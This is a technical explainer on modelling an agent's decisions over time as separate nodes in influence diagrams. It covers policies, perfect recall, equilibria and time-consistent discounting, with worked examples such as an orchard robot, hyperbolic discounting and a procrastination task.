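# How one agent's decisions over time can be modelled as separate decision nodes

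## Decisions, information and utilities in an influence diagram

Some agents act more than once, such as a saver who puts money aside each year or a robot that crosses a building step by step. A modeller can treat such an agent's whole course of action as a single decision or include a separate decision for each moment. The separate decisions may all serve one goal, or each may serve the goal of its own moment, as if a different person made it. These models can give different predictions for the same agent, because a plan that is best at the start may no longer look best halfway through.

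An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem that shows which variables an agent controls, what it knows when it makes each choice, and which quantities it tries to maximise. It suits the comparison because each way of modelling the agent gives a different diagram.

### Origins

The idea of splitting one player into several goes back at least to Harold Kuhn's 1953 paper on games in the form of trees. Kuhn sorted each player's moves into information sets, which are groups of positions the player cannot tell apart. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, note that Kuhn imagined one agent for each information set, so that a player resembles a team whose members each act in one situation. The agents helped with interpretation, but Kuhn's main definitions did not need them.

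Two years later, the economist Robert Strotz gave a reason for the split in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He considered a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of goods over time and can reconsider the plan at any later date. If the consumer weights future satisfactions by their distance from the present, the consumer will generally abandon today's best plan later, even when nothing unexpected happens. A consumer who foresees this can rule out the later options in advance or choose a plan that takes the later change of mind into account.

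Influence diagrams came from decision analysis, the applied study of difficult choices. *Comment on influence diagram retrospective* (2006) traces their first use to a 1973 model of political conflicts in the Persian Gulf, used to measure the value of information collected by the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The region had too many possible scenarios for a conventional decision tree, which needs a branch for each one. *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005; first printed in 1984) presented the diagram as a description that computers can process and people without technical training can read. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) extended the method to problems with several decision makers.

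### Nodes and arrows

Each node in the diagram is a variable. A chance node, usually drawn as a circle, has a value that the environment determines with some probability. A decision node, usually a square, is a point where an agent chooses an action using specified information. A utility node, usually a diamond, has an expected value that some decision maker tries to maximize.

An arrow into a chance node or a utility node means that the variable at its tail influences the variable at its head. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, often drawn as a dotted line, and means that the agent knows the value of the variable at the tail when it acts. The arrows never form a loop. If all of them, including the information links, run from cause to effect, the graph is a causal influence diagram.

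*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The recommendation is the decision, and the user's fitness is the utility. The best intake depends on the user's physical activity, but the program observes only a step count from a fitness tracker. The diagram therefore has an information link from step count to recommendation, and the absence of a link from physical activity shows that the program doesn't observe it directly.

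An agent that acts repeatedly can be modelled with a separate decision node for each action. The standard model of repeated action is the Markov decision process, in which an environment is in some state at each time step, an agent acts, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. To turn the process into an influence diagram, the modeller unrolls it, giving every time step its own copy of each variable. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses $S_i$ for the state at step $i$, $A_i$ for the action and $R_i$ for the reward. A process with two actions has chance nodes $S_1, S_2, S_3$, decision nodes $A_1, A_2$ and utility nodes $R_1, R_2, R_3$.

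Suppose a fruit-picking robot starts at the gate of an orchard. Its first action takes it either to the lower row, where it picks fruit worth 2, or onto a hill path, where nothing grows. Its second action is to continue or to turn back. If it continues in the lower row, it picks another 2. If it continues on the path, it reaches the upper row with probability 0.9 and picks fruit worth 5; with probability 0.1 it gets stuck on the path and picks nothing. Turning back leads to the gate and a reward of 0. The diagram for this problem has nine arrows:

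- $S_1 \to R_1$: the robot's starting place determines its first reward, which is 0 at the gate.
- $S_1 \to A_1$, an information link: the robot knows where it is when it chooses its first action.
- $S_1 \to S_2$ and $A_1 \to S_2$: its next place depends on where it was and on what it did.
- $S_2 \to R_2$: the second reward is 2 in the lower row and 0 on the path.
- $S_2 \to A_2$, an information link: the robot knows which of the two places it has reached before it continues or turns back.
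- $S_2 \to S_3$ and $A_2 \to S_3$: its last place depends on its second place and its second action, with the 0.9 chance of success on the path.
- $S_3 \to R_3$: the last reward is 5 in the upper row, 2 in the lower row and 0 elsewhere.

No arrow runs directly from $A_1$ to $R_3$, because the first action affects the last reward only by changing which places the robot passes through. There are also no links from $S_1$ or $A_1$ to $A_2$. Everitt and colleagues omit them because the past is irrelevant to an optimal choice once the agent knows the current state and how the process works, though they regard a diagram with the extra links as equally fair. If the agent does not know how its environment works, links from past states and rewards become essential, because those states and rewards are evidence about the environment.

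### Decision rules, policies and expected utility

A modeller supplies probabilities for every variable except the decisions, which the agent chooses. A decision rule maps the information at one decision node to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A policy consists of one decision rule for each of the agent's decision nodes. At $A_1$ the robot has two actions and faces only one situation, so it has two deterministic rules. At $A_2$ it faces two possible situations with two actions in each, so it has four deterministic rules. The robot therefore has $2 \times 4 = 8$ deterministic policies.

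Write $\mathrm{pa}_V$ for the values of the variables with arrows into $V$, and $\pi_D$ for the decision rule at decision node $D$. A policy $\pi$ together with the modeller's probabilities gives every complete outcome $v$ a probability:

$$P^{\pi}(v) = \prod_{V \text{ not a decision}} P(v_V \mid \mathrm{pa}_V) \; \prod_{D \text{ a decision}} \pi_D(d \mid \mathrm{pa}_D)$$

The expected utility of the policy is the average, under these probabilities, of the sum of the agent's utility nodes:

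$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{U} U \;\Big|\; \pi\Big] = \sum_{v} P^{\pi}(v) \sum_{U} u_U(v)$$

where $u_U(v)$ is the value of utility node $U$ in outcome $v$. An optimal policy is one that makes $V^{\pi}$ as large as possible. If the robot takes the path and continues, two outcomes are possible, one with total reward 5 and probability 0.9 and one with total reward 0 and probability 0.1. The expected utility is 4.5. The lower row followed by "continue" gives $0 + 2 + 2 = 4$ for certain. A robot that tosses a fair coin between path and lower row at $A_1$, and always continues at $A_2$, gets 4.25.

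An artificial agent's utility node need not correspond to any signal inside the machine. If developers freeze a system's policy after training, it may receive no reward in use. Everitt and colleagues accept that the utility is then "a kind of fiction", but they keep it because the system still acts as if it were pursuing the reward from its training. On this view, a utility node is justified if it helps to predict behaviour.

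### One process in three drawings

The most compact diagram of the orchard replaces $A_1$ and $A_2$ with a single decision node whose options are the eight whole policies. Arrows run from this node to $S_2$ and $S_3$. No information link enters it, because the agent chooses before it observes anything, and each policy already contains a response to whatever the agent may later observe. The diagram assumes that the agent never revisits its choice, which is reasonable for a person who can bind their own later conduct or for a program with a frozen policy. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, count the choice of a policy in a Markov decision process among the problems that a single decision node can represent. They also mention an intermediate version, in which the modeller keeps one decision and fixes the policies for the later ones. In the orchard, $A_2$ would become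 a chance node that always has the value "continue", and only $A_1$ would remain a decision.

The nine-arrow diagram becomes a one-agent diagram if both decision nodes belong to the robot. This version assumes that the robot chooses each action using the information available at that time, and that the same sum, $R_1 + R_2 + R_3$, is used to evaluate both choices. The highest attainable value is again 4.5, because the possible pairs of decision rules are the same eight policies. The diagram does not show whether the robot picks its two rules together or one at a time. It also allows the rules to differ between nodes, so a shared decision rule would be an additional assumption.

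In a multi-agent influence diagram, every decision node and every utility node belongs to a particular agent, shown by colour or a superscript. A two-agent drawing of the orchard gives $A_1$ to one agent and $A_2$ to another, and the modeller must specify which rewards each agent cares about. If the first agent's utility is $R_2$ and the second's is $R_3$, the first goes to the lower row, because 2 is more than 0, and the second continues there, for a total of 4. If the first agent's utility is instead $R_2 + R_3$, it foresees that the second would continue on the path, so it compares an expected 4.5 with 4 and takes the path. Splitting the robot into two agents therefore does not change the prediction by itself, but the prediction does change when the first agent does not count the last reward.

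In their formal model, Heymann and colleagues likewise specify what two decision makers, Alice and Bob, can do and observe, but leave open whether they belong to one player or two. Kuhn assigns a separate agent to each information set, which divides the robot more finely than either drawing with separate decisions does. The robot would have three agents, one at the gate, one in the lower row and one on the path. A decision node instead covers all the situations the robot might face at one step.

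### Perfect recall

An agent has perfect recall if at each decision it still knows everything it knew and did before. In *Reasoning about causality in games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) define this in terms of the graph. The agent's decisions must have an order in which each decision, and every node with a link into it, also has a link into every later decision. The nine-arrow orchard diagram strictly lacks perfect recall under this definition, since the only link into $A_2$ is from $S_2$. The robot loses no information, though, because it always starts at the gate and its second place reveals its first action.

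Perfect recall matters most when an agent randomises. The agent can choose a whole policy at random at the start, as the policy-node drawing allows, or choose an action at random separately at each decision node. Kuhn's theorem states that under perfect recall the two methods can produce the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Heymann and colleagues prove this, along with a converse, for games with continuous ranges of actions.

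Randomising over whole policies and randomising separately at each decision can give different results when an agent forgets its earlier choices. For example, an agent sets a switch up or down, forgets its position, and then sets a second switch. A lottery over whole policies can put both switches up half the time and both down the other half. Separate tosses of a fair coin cannot do this, because they leave the switches mismatched half the time. If the diagram had a link from the first switch to the second decision, the agent could toss a coin to set the first switch and then set the second to match.

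### Best responses and equilibria

When several agents act, one agent's best policy may depend on the others' policies. A best response is a policy that maximizes an agent's expected utility when the other agents' policies are fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which every policy is a best response to the rest.

Some Nash equilibria depend on threats that nobody would carry out. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, describe two taxis that stop in turn outside one of two neighbouring hotels, an expensive one with better tips and a cheap one. The second taxi sees where the first has stopped, and if both choose the same hotel, each is less likely to get a passenger. Suppose the second taxi's policy is to stop at the expensive hotel wherever the first stops. The first taxi's best response is then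 the cheap hotel, and the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. But if the first taxi stopped at the expensive hotel, the second would get a utility of 2 by joining it and 3 by going to the cheap one, so it would have no reason to follow its policy.

A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such cases. It is a set of policies that forms a Nash equilibrium in the whole game and in every subgame. A subgame is a part of the game that can be solved on its own, such as the second taxi's choice after the first has parked. The taxi game has three Nash equilibria in deterministic policies, but only one is subgame perfect. In that equilibrium, the first taxi takes the expensive hotel and the second takes whichever hotel is free. The same reasoning applies when the two players are successive selves, meaning one agent at different steps. An earlier self that relies on a later one has to predict what the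 later self will want to do.

### Mechanism nodes

An ordinary influence diagram shows what an agent knows when it acts, but not what its decision rule depends on. Mechanism nodes can show this. Each one is a variable that represents how another variable is determined. For a chance or utility node, it gives the node's probabilities conditional on its parents, and for a decision node, it is the decision rule.

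*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) explains the idea with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1, and finding it gives a utility of 1. The mouse's chance of finding the cheese is $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$ if it chooses right and 0.3 if it chooses left. The diagram has a decision node for the choice, a chance node for the position and a utility node for the cheese, linked in that order.

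Each of these nodes then gets a mechanism node with an arrow into it. Arrows also run from the mechanisms of position and cheese to the mouse's decision rule, because the best rule depends on both. If someone changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, and the mouse can learn this over repeated trials, its rule switches to "left" and it again finds cheese 70% of the time. This is an intervention on a mechanism node, to which the agent can adapt. If the change comes after the mouse has settled on its rule, the mouse still goes right and succeeds 30% of the time. Kenton and colleagues use experiments of this kind to work out which variables in a system are decisions and which are the utilities those decisions serve.

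With several decision nodes, arrows can also run from one decision rule to another. They represent a relation that Koller and Milch had earlier named strategic relevance. One decision is strategically relevant to another if the decision maker has to consider the rule at the first to find the best rule at the second. In the orchard, the rule at $A_2$ is relevant to $A_1$ because if the robot would turn back on the path, the path is worth 0 and the lower row is the better choice. The rule at $A_1$ is not relevant to $A_2$, because the robot can see where it is by then. The arrow therefore runs from the rule at the later decision to the rule at the earlier one. When an agent's relevance arrows form no loop, as here, the agent has what Hammond and colleagues call sufficient recall. This condition is weaker than perfect recall, and if every agent meets it, the game has at least one Nash equilibrium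 in policies that randomise separately at each decision node.

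## What a step's utility is, and when the steps agree

In the two-agent drawing of the orchard, the robot's first choice depended on whether the first agent's utility included the last reward. A modeller who gives an agent one decision node per step has to decide which rewards each node's utility includes. The phrase "each action optimises that step's utility" can mean three different things, and the choice between them affects whether the agent will stick to its own plans.

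### Three readings of a step's utility

Let $r_k$ be the reward that follows the action at step $k$. In the orchard, $r_1$ is the fruit from the place the robot reaches first ($R_2$ in the diagram), and $r_2$ is the fruit from the place it reaches last ($R_3$).

On the narrowest reading, the action at step $k$ maximises only the immediate reward, $r_k$. The robot then goes to the lower row, as it did in the two-agent drawing when the first agent ignored the last reward.

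A wider reading counts all the rewards still to come, weighted as the agent weights them at that step. The action at step $k$ then maximises

$$J_k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge k} d^k_t \, r_t\Big]$$

where $d^k_t$ is the weight that the agent gives at step $k$ to the reward of step $t$. Suppose that at step 1 the robot gives weight 1 to $r_1$ and weight $w$ to $r_2$. The path is worth $4.5w$ and the lower row $2 + 2w$, so the robot takes the path only if $w$ is above 0.8.

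The phrase can also mean that the agent chooses every action to maximize the same sum, $\sum_t w_t r_t$, with weights that stay the same throughout its life. This sum includes rewards already received, but the agent can ignore them when it compares actions because it can no longer change them. With equal weights, the robot takes the path, as before.

The formula for $J_k$ covers all of these cases. If $d^k_k = 1$ and all later weights are 0, only the immediate reward counts. If $d^k_t = w_t$ at every step $k$, the agent maximises one fixed weighted sum of rewards throughout. The step objective is whatever the action at step $k$ maximises.

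### Time consistency

A plan here means a whole policy. Step objectives are time-consistent if a plan that is best at one step is still best, for the part that remains, at every later step. In symbols, suppose that policy $\pi$ maximises the objective of step $j$. Then for every later step $k$, and every history $h$ that can arise under $\pi$ by that time,

$$J_k(\pi \mid h) \ge J_k(\pi' \mid h) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi'$$

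where $J_k(\pi \mid h)$ is the value of following $\pi$ from $h$ onward, judged by the objective of step $k$. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, use this definition with the initial time as step $j$. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, expresses the same idea as a comparison between two ways of continuing after an action. The agent ranks one continuation above the other today if and only if it will rank them that way tomorrow, once the action has taken effect.

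This constrains the agent's plans, but its conduct can still change a good deal over time. An investor who sells after bad news is consistent if the plan was to sell after such news. An agent may also save in every year but its last and then spend heavily, provided that it planned to do so from the start.

Some authors apply the term "time-consistent" to the policy an agent settles on, not to its objectives. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, call a policy optimal and time-consistent if it picks the best action after every history, given that the same policy will pick the later actions. They attribute inconsistency to bad planning, in which the agent wrongly anticipates its own actions. But an agent whose step objectives conflict can meet a condition like this if it correctly predicts its later choices. *Beyond the Bellman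 Recursion* (2026), which computes policies for agents with unusual discounting, describes one set of weights as time-inconsistent and the policy computed for it as a time-consistent equilibrium.

One practical sign of conflicting objectives is that the agent would accept a loss now to restrict its own later choices. The forum post *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* applies this test to a robot that is penalized when a move changes how well it could pursue some other goal. The robot gains by temporarily disabling moves it never intends to make, because without them it could not pursue the other goal, however close it got.

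### Which weights are time-consistent

In Paul Samuelson's 1937 discounting model, the weight on a reward depends only on its delay, $t - k$, so every step uses the same list of weights, counted from its own time. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, let each step have its own list, as in the formula for $J_k$. They point out that children plan a few months or at most years ahead, while adults also think about retirement.

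Their main theorem identifies the weights that are time-consistent whatever the environment. They are those for which each step $k$ has a number $\alpha_k > 0$ such that

$$d^k_t = \alpha_k \, d^1_t \quad \text{for all } t \ge k$$

For the steps to agree, each step's weights on the remaining rewards must be proportional to the first step's weights on those rewards. The agent may scale all the weights up or down together as time passes, but it may not change the rate at which it would trade one future reward for another.

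One direction of the proof is short. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies the value of every policy by that number, so the best policy stays the best.

Conversely, suppose the weights are not proportional. Then two future steps, $t_1 < t_2$, have a different relative weight at step 1 than at step $k$. Let the agent choose at step $k$ between a reward of $r$ at $t_1$ and a reward of 1 at $t_2$. The earlier reward is better under step 1's weights if $r > d^1_{t_2}/d^1_{t_1}$, and under step $k$'s weights if $r > d^k_{t_2}/d^k_{t_1}$. If $r$ lies between these two ratios, the agent plans one choice at step 1 and prefers the other at step $k$.

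Suppose an agent with hyperbolic weights, $1/(1 + \text{delay})$, can take a reward of 0.6 at step 2 or wait for a reward of 1 at step 3. At step 1, the rewards have weights 1/2 and 1/3, so they are worth 0.3 and about 0.33, and the agent plans to wait. At step 2, the weights are 1 and 1/2, so the rewards are worth 0.6 and 0.5, and the agent takes the first. The choice changes because the ratio of the later weight to the earlier one falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and 0.6 lies between those ratios.

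The theorem also rules out a weight that is zero at one step and positive at another. An agent that counts only immediate rewards has such weights. At step 1 it is indifferent among all its later actions, so no later choice goes against a preference it held then. But it still fails Lattimore and Hutter's definition, which requires the two steps to have exactly the same best plans for the remaining future, because it would reject at step 2 some of the plans that tie for best at step 1.

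The theorem covers all environments, so an agent with inconsistent weights need not change its mind in any particular one. The orchard robot never changes its mind, because only one reward remains at its second step and any positive weight on that reward leads to the same action.

### Exponential, hyperbolic, sliding-horizon and fixed-lifetime weights

The theorem means that testing any weighting only requires checking whether the ratio between the weights of two future steps depends on when the agent evaluates them.

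| Weights | $d^k_t$ for $t \ge k$ | Weight of step $t+1$ relative to step $t$ | Time-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $\gamma^{t-k}$, with $0 < \gamma < 1$ | $\gamma$ at every step $k$ | Yes |
| Hyperbolic | $1/(1+\kappa(t-k))$, with $\kappa > 0$ | Falls as $t$ gets closer | No |
| Sliding horizon | 1 for the next $H$ steps, then 0 | Drops to 0 at an edge that moves with $k$ | No |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to step $m$, then 0 | Drops to 0 after step $m$, for every $k$ | Yes |

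For exponential weights, $\alpha_k = \gamma^{1-k}$. No other weights that depend only on delay are consistent. Strotz had shown this in continuous time, and the discrete version follows from the theorem. If the weights depend only on delay, then $d^2_{t+1} = d^1_t$, and if they are also consistent, then $d^2_{t+1} = \alpha_2 d^1_{t+1}$. Together these give $d^1_{t+1} = d^1_t/\alpha_2$, so each weight is the same fraction of the one before.

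A sliding horizon can leave an agent with no reward at all. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can stop at any step and collect a single reward, which is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. It gets nothing for waiting. Suppose the agent counts only the current step and the next one. At step 1 it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at step 2, and waits. At step 2 it compares 2/3 with 3/4, and waits again. The same happens at every later step, so it never collects a reward.

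An agent with exponential weights and $\gamma = 0.9$ assigns values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.5832 to stopping at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively. It plans to stop at step 3 and does so. An agent with a fixed lifetime of ten steps plans to stop at step 10 for a reward of 10/11 and never prefers anything else. Lattimore and Hutter observe that game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead also have a sliding horizon. Serious inconsistency seems rare in such programs, presumably because few strategic games have rewards that keep improving in this way.

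Hyperbolic weights are time-consistent if delay is always counted from the same starting point, but not if the count restarts at each step. Moghimi and colleagues discuss a choice, first posed by Fedus and colleagues in 2019, between \$1 at some time and \$1.10 one period later. Suppose a period is a day and $\kappa = 1$. On day 0 the agent prefers \$1 immediately to \$1.10 tomorrow, but it prefers \$1.10 on day 366 to \$1 on day 365, because those two days have nearly equal weights. If the count restarts each day, the agent takes the \$1 when day 365 arrives. If the agent always counts from day 0, it waits for the \$1.10 as planned, because it uses the same weighted sum every day.

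That consistency requires a policy that depends on the date, since the agent must answer the same offer differently on day 0 and day 365. According to Moghimi and colleagues, the earlier method of Fedus and colleagues didn't account for this and used one rule for all dates. Moghimi and colleagues' date-dependent version earned higher returns, including on Atari video games.

Inconsistency can also come from a discount factor that changes as the agent ages. In *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023) give an agent a choice between 100 at step 3 and 110 at step 4. At step 0 it discounts by 0.95 per step, which makes the rewards worth 85.7 and 89.6, so it plans to wait for the larger one. At step 1 its factor falls to 0.75, which makes them worth 56.3 and 46.4, so it now prefers the smaller one. At any given step this agent discounts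 the whole future at a single rate, but that rate differs between steps. A hyperbolic discounter instead uses the same set of weights at every step, with a discount rate that varies with delay. *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* combines the two patterns in a test problem where the steepness of a hyperbolic curve depends on the date of the decision.

However, uneven discounting need not cause conflict. Weights of $t^{-\beta}$, where $t$ is the date and $\beta > 1$, are consistent even though they make the agent more farsighted as it ages. The discount factor may also depend on the agent's state, and the framework in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) allows this. Pitis shows that if an agent's preferences are dynamically consistent and satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, they can always be represented by making the value of an action its immediate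 reward plus a factor times the value of what follows, where the factor may vary with the state and the action.

Small departures from consistency cause limited loss. Lattimore and Hutter define the loss as the difference between the value of the best plan and the value the agent gets by following its latest plan at every step, both measured with step 1's weights. Roughly, this loss cannot exceed the sum of the differences between each step's weights and the next step's. For example, an agent with weights $0.9^t$ and rewards between 0 and 1 that looks only 50 steps ahead to save computation loses at most about 0.05 out of a possible total of nearly 9.

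### Changing one's mind and ranking by delay

Evidence for inconsistency in people often comes from questions about delayed payments. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) reports that many people prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but reverse that preference 30 days later, when the choice is between \$100 today and \$110 tomorrow. An experimenter who asks about both pairs on the same day learns that the person's ranking depends on how far away the payments are, which is different from learning that the ranking changes over time.

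Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes three properties that are often conflated in this evidence. Preferences are stationary if, on any given day, delaying two payments by the same length of time doesn't change how the person ranks them. They are time-invariant if the ranking depends only on how far off the payments are, not on the calendar date. They are time-consistent if the person ranks two payments with fixed dates the same way no matter when they do the ranking.

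Any two of these properties imply the third. For example, suppose that a person's preferences are stationary and time-invariant, and that today the person is indifferent between one payment in 30 days and another in 31. By time invariance, the person will in 30 days be indifferent between the same amounts paid 30 and 31 days after that. By stationarity, the person will then also be indifferent if both payments are brought forward by 30 days, which puts them on their original dates. Samuelson's sliding weights have time invariance built in, and under that assumption a reversal on a single day does predict a later change of mind.

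Halevy tested the assumption on economics students in British Columbia. They chose between a payment and a slightly different one a week later. The earlier payment was due either immediately or in four weeks. Four weeks later they chose again. More than half were time-consistent, but only three-quarters of these had stationary preferences. About half of the inconsistent students did have stationary preferences, so their preferences must have changed with the date. A single list of weights that slides forward would be the wrong model for those students. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says that time consistency has some intuitive appeal as a requirement of rationality, but stationarity has none.

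### The task example

Three steps are enough to show a reversal. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) imagine someone who must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films get better each week, so the utility lost by missing one rises from 3 to 5, 8 and 13. The reward comes later and is the same whenever the person writes the report.

This example uses only the first three Saturdays, as steps 1, 2 and 3. A person must do a task exactly once, at a utility loss of 3 at step 1, 5 at step 2 or 8 at step 3. If the task is still undone, the person can only do it or wait at steps 1 and 2, and must do it at step 3. At every step the person counts an immediate loss in full and halves all later losses.

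| | Task at step 1 | Task at step 2 | Task at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual cost | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Cost as judged at step 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Cost as judged at step 2 | | 5 | 4 |

At step 1, the person most prefers to do the task at step 2, then at step 1, then at step 3, with utilities of −2.5, −3 and −4. At step 2, doing the task immediately has a utility of −5 and waiting has a utility of −4, so the person now prefers step 3, which ranked last at step 1, even though they have learned nothing new.

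The steps conflict under Lattimore and Hutter's condition because no single factor turns step 1's weights on steps 2 and 3 into step 2's weights on them. At step 1, the weights on steps 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so steps 2 and 3 count equally. At step 2, the weights on steps 2 and 3 are 1 and 1/2, so step 2 counts twice as much as step 3.

Whether the preference reverses depends on the costs as well as the weights. At step 1, the person prefers doing the task at step 2 to doing it at step 3 if the actual cost is lower at step 2. At step 2, the person prefers to wait if the task would cost less than twice as much at step 3. Since the cost at step 2 is 5, the preference reverses only if the cost at step 3 is between 5 and 10. If it were 11, the person would plan at step 1 to do the task at step 2 and would still want to do it then.

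O'Donoghue and Rabin take this weighting from a 1968 model by Phelps and Pollak, which multiplies everything after the present by a factor $\beta$, on top of ordinary exponential discounting. Here $\beta$ is 1/2 and there is no other discounting. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* describes the scheme as a tractable approximation to hyperbolic discounting. What the person does depends on whether they foresee changing their mind and whether they can commit themselves in advance. The discussion of decision nodes with different utilities covers these cases.

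### Adding goals with different discount factors

An agent can become inconsistent by combining goals that are each consistent. In one such case, which Pitis calls the "Procrastinator's Peril", an agent either works or plays each day. Play is worth 0.5 on the day and has a discount factor of 0.5, which is low because the agent cares little about future play. Work is worth 0.3 on the day and has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a course of action by adding up the discounted values of its play and work.

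| Course of action | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for one day only. But the next day the agent faces the same choice with the same values, and again it prefers to play that day and work from the day after. If it keeps acting on its latest plan, it plays forever and ends up with the worst of the four.

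Seen from today, playing tomorrow is worth $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ and working tomorrow is worth $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$, so the agent slightly prefers to work. When tomorrow comes, playing is worth 0.5 and working is worth 0.3, so the agent prefers to play. Each goal's own weights are exponential and pass Lattimore and Hutter's test, but the preference reverses because the weight of play relative to work on a given day rises as that day approaches.

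Pitis proves that the problem is general. Suppose an agent combines several goals, each with consistent preferences, and is indifferent between two courses of action whenever they are equally good for every goal. Suppose also that its combined preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility and depend only on the current state. If the goals can have different discount factors, the combined preferences cannot always be time-consistent. The proof uses two courses of action that are equally good for the first goal but not for the second. Only the second goal then affects the choice between them, so the combined preferences must discount as that goal does. By the same argument with the goals swapped, the combined preferences must also discount as the first goal does, which is impossible if the two discount factors differ.

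Letting the combined reward depend on the past solves this problem. In the example, the agent could keep the weights it had on the first day, so that play $n$ days later counts for $0.5^n$ and work for $0.9^n$. It would then play once and work from then on. Pitis achieves this by adding a little information to the state, with one extra parameter for each goal. Similarly, Millner and Heal (2018) conclude that a group of people with different discount factors can choose consistently over time if its preferences can change with the calendar date.

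Under this solution, however, the more patient goal gradually outweighs the other. After ten days, a unit of play counts for less than 0.3% of a unit of work. If the two goals belonged to different people, say a couple sharing a household robot, the impatient partner would soon have almost no influence. Pitis therefore also considers a rule that gives up some consistency to treat later generations more fairly.

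### Mean minus variance

Steps can conflict even without discounting. He and Zhou (2021), in *Who Are I*, find two sources of inconsistency in a broad class of objectives. The objective may depend on the time or state from which the agent evaluates it, as in the task example, or it may be nonlinear in an expected value.

A common criterion in finance is of the nonlinear kind. It scores an investment by its average payoff minus some multiple of its variance, which is the average squared distance of the payoff from its mean. Suppose that a coin pays 0 on tails, while on heads the agent can choose a payment of 2 or 10, and that the multiple is 1/4. Before the toss, the two plans score as follows:

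- Choosing 2 gives a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, for a score of $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$.
- Choosing 10 gives a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, for a score of $5 - 25/4 = -1.25$.

The agent therefore plans to take 2. If the coin lands heads, no uncertainty remains, so both variances are zero. The scores are then 2 and 10, and the agent wants 10.

The plan already allowed for the news from the toss, since it concerned only what to do after heads. The problem is that a large payment on heads increases the spread between heads and tails, which counts against the payment before the toss but not afterwards, when the calculation no longer includes tails. An ordinary utility node cannot behave this way, because expected utility is a sum over outcomes, so the best choice after heads does not depend on what would have happened after tails. *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem* (2023) explains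 this using Bellman's principle, by which the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from wherever it starts. The principle often fails when an objective does not split into separate terms for each time.

Investors commonly respond by optimising once at the start, as *Time-Consistent Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection in Discrete and Continuous Time* (2012) describes, although the resulting plan will not be optimal by the same criterion later. *Dynamic Approaches for Some Time Inconsistent Problems* (2016) shows that in one simple model, changing the multiple on variance over time in the right way removes the conflict. This would not help in the coin example, because after heads there is no variance left to multiply.

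Another remedy replaces the mean in the variance with a target that the agent fixes in advance. With a target of 1, a payment of $x$ scores $x - \tfrac{1}{4}(x-1)^2$. On heads, 2 scores 1.75 and 10 scores −10.25, both before and after the toss. The variance is the smallest average squared distance that any target can give. An agent that tries every target at the start and keeps the best combination of target and plan therefore finds the plan with the highest mean-variance score. Moghimi and colleagues use this method for a family of risk measures that includes mean minus variance. Their agent also keeps a running total of past rewards so it can judge each later action by the original objective. In the coin example, such an agent accepts 2 on heads even though 10 is available for certain.

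## Separate decision nodes with a common utility

An agent that judges every step by the same fixed sum of rewards has no reason to abandon its best plan later. It may still fail to find that plan if it chooses its decision rules one at a time, because the best rule at one node can depend on the rule at another. Whether choosing rules this way works depends on what the agent remembers and the order in which it chooses them.

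### Backward induction

Backward induction solves the last decision first. In the orchard, that decision is whether to continue or turn back. Continuing is worth more on the path and in the lower row, so the robot continues in either place. Given that, taking the path is worth 4.5 and taking the lower row is worth 4, so the robot takes the path.

The agent makes three comparisons instead of evaluating eight policies. An agent that can face 20 situations, with two actions in each, has more than a million deterministic policies but needs only 20 comparisons.

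The method relies on perfect recall. Let $h$ be everything the agent knows at its last decision, $n$, and let $x$ be everything it does not know. Under perfect recall, $h$ includes what the agent knew and did at each earlier decision $j$, written $h_j$ and $a_j$. If the agent now takes action $a$, the probability of $x$ is

$$P^{\pi}(x \mid h, a) = \frac{q(x,h,a)\,\prod_{j<n} \pi_j(a_j \mid h_j)}{\sum_{x'} q(x',h,a)\,\prod_{j<n} \pi_j(a_j \mid h_j)}$$

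where $q$ is the product of the probabilities at the chance nodes. The product of earlier decision rules depends only on $h$, so it is the same above and below the line and cancels. The earlier rules affect how often the agent reaches $h$, but not which action is best there. Some last rule is therefore best whatever the earlier rules are.

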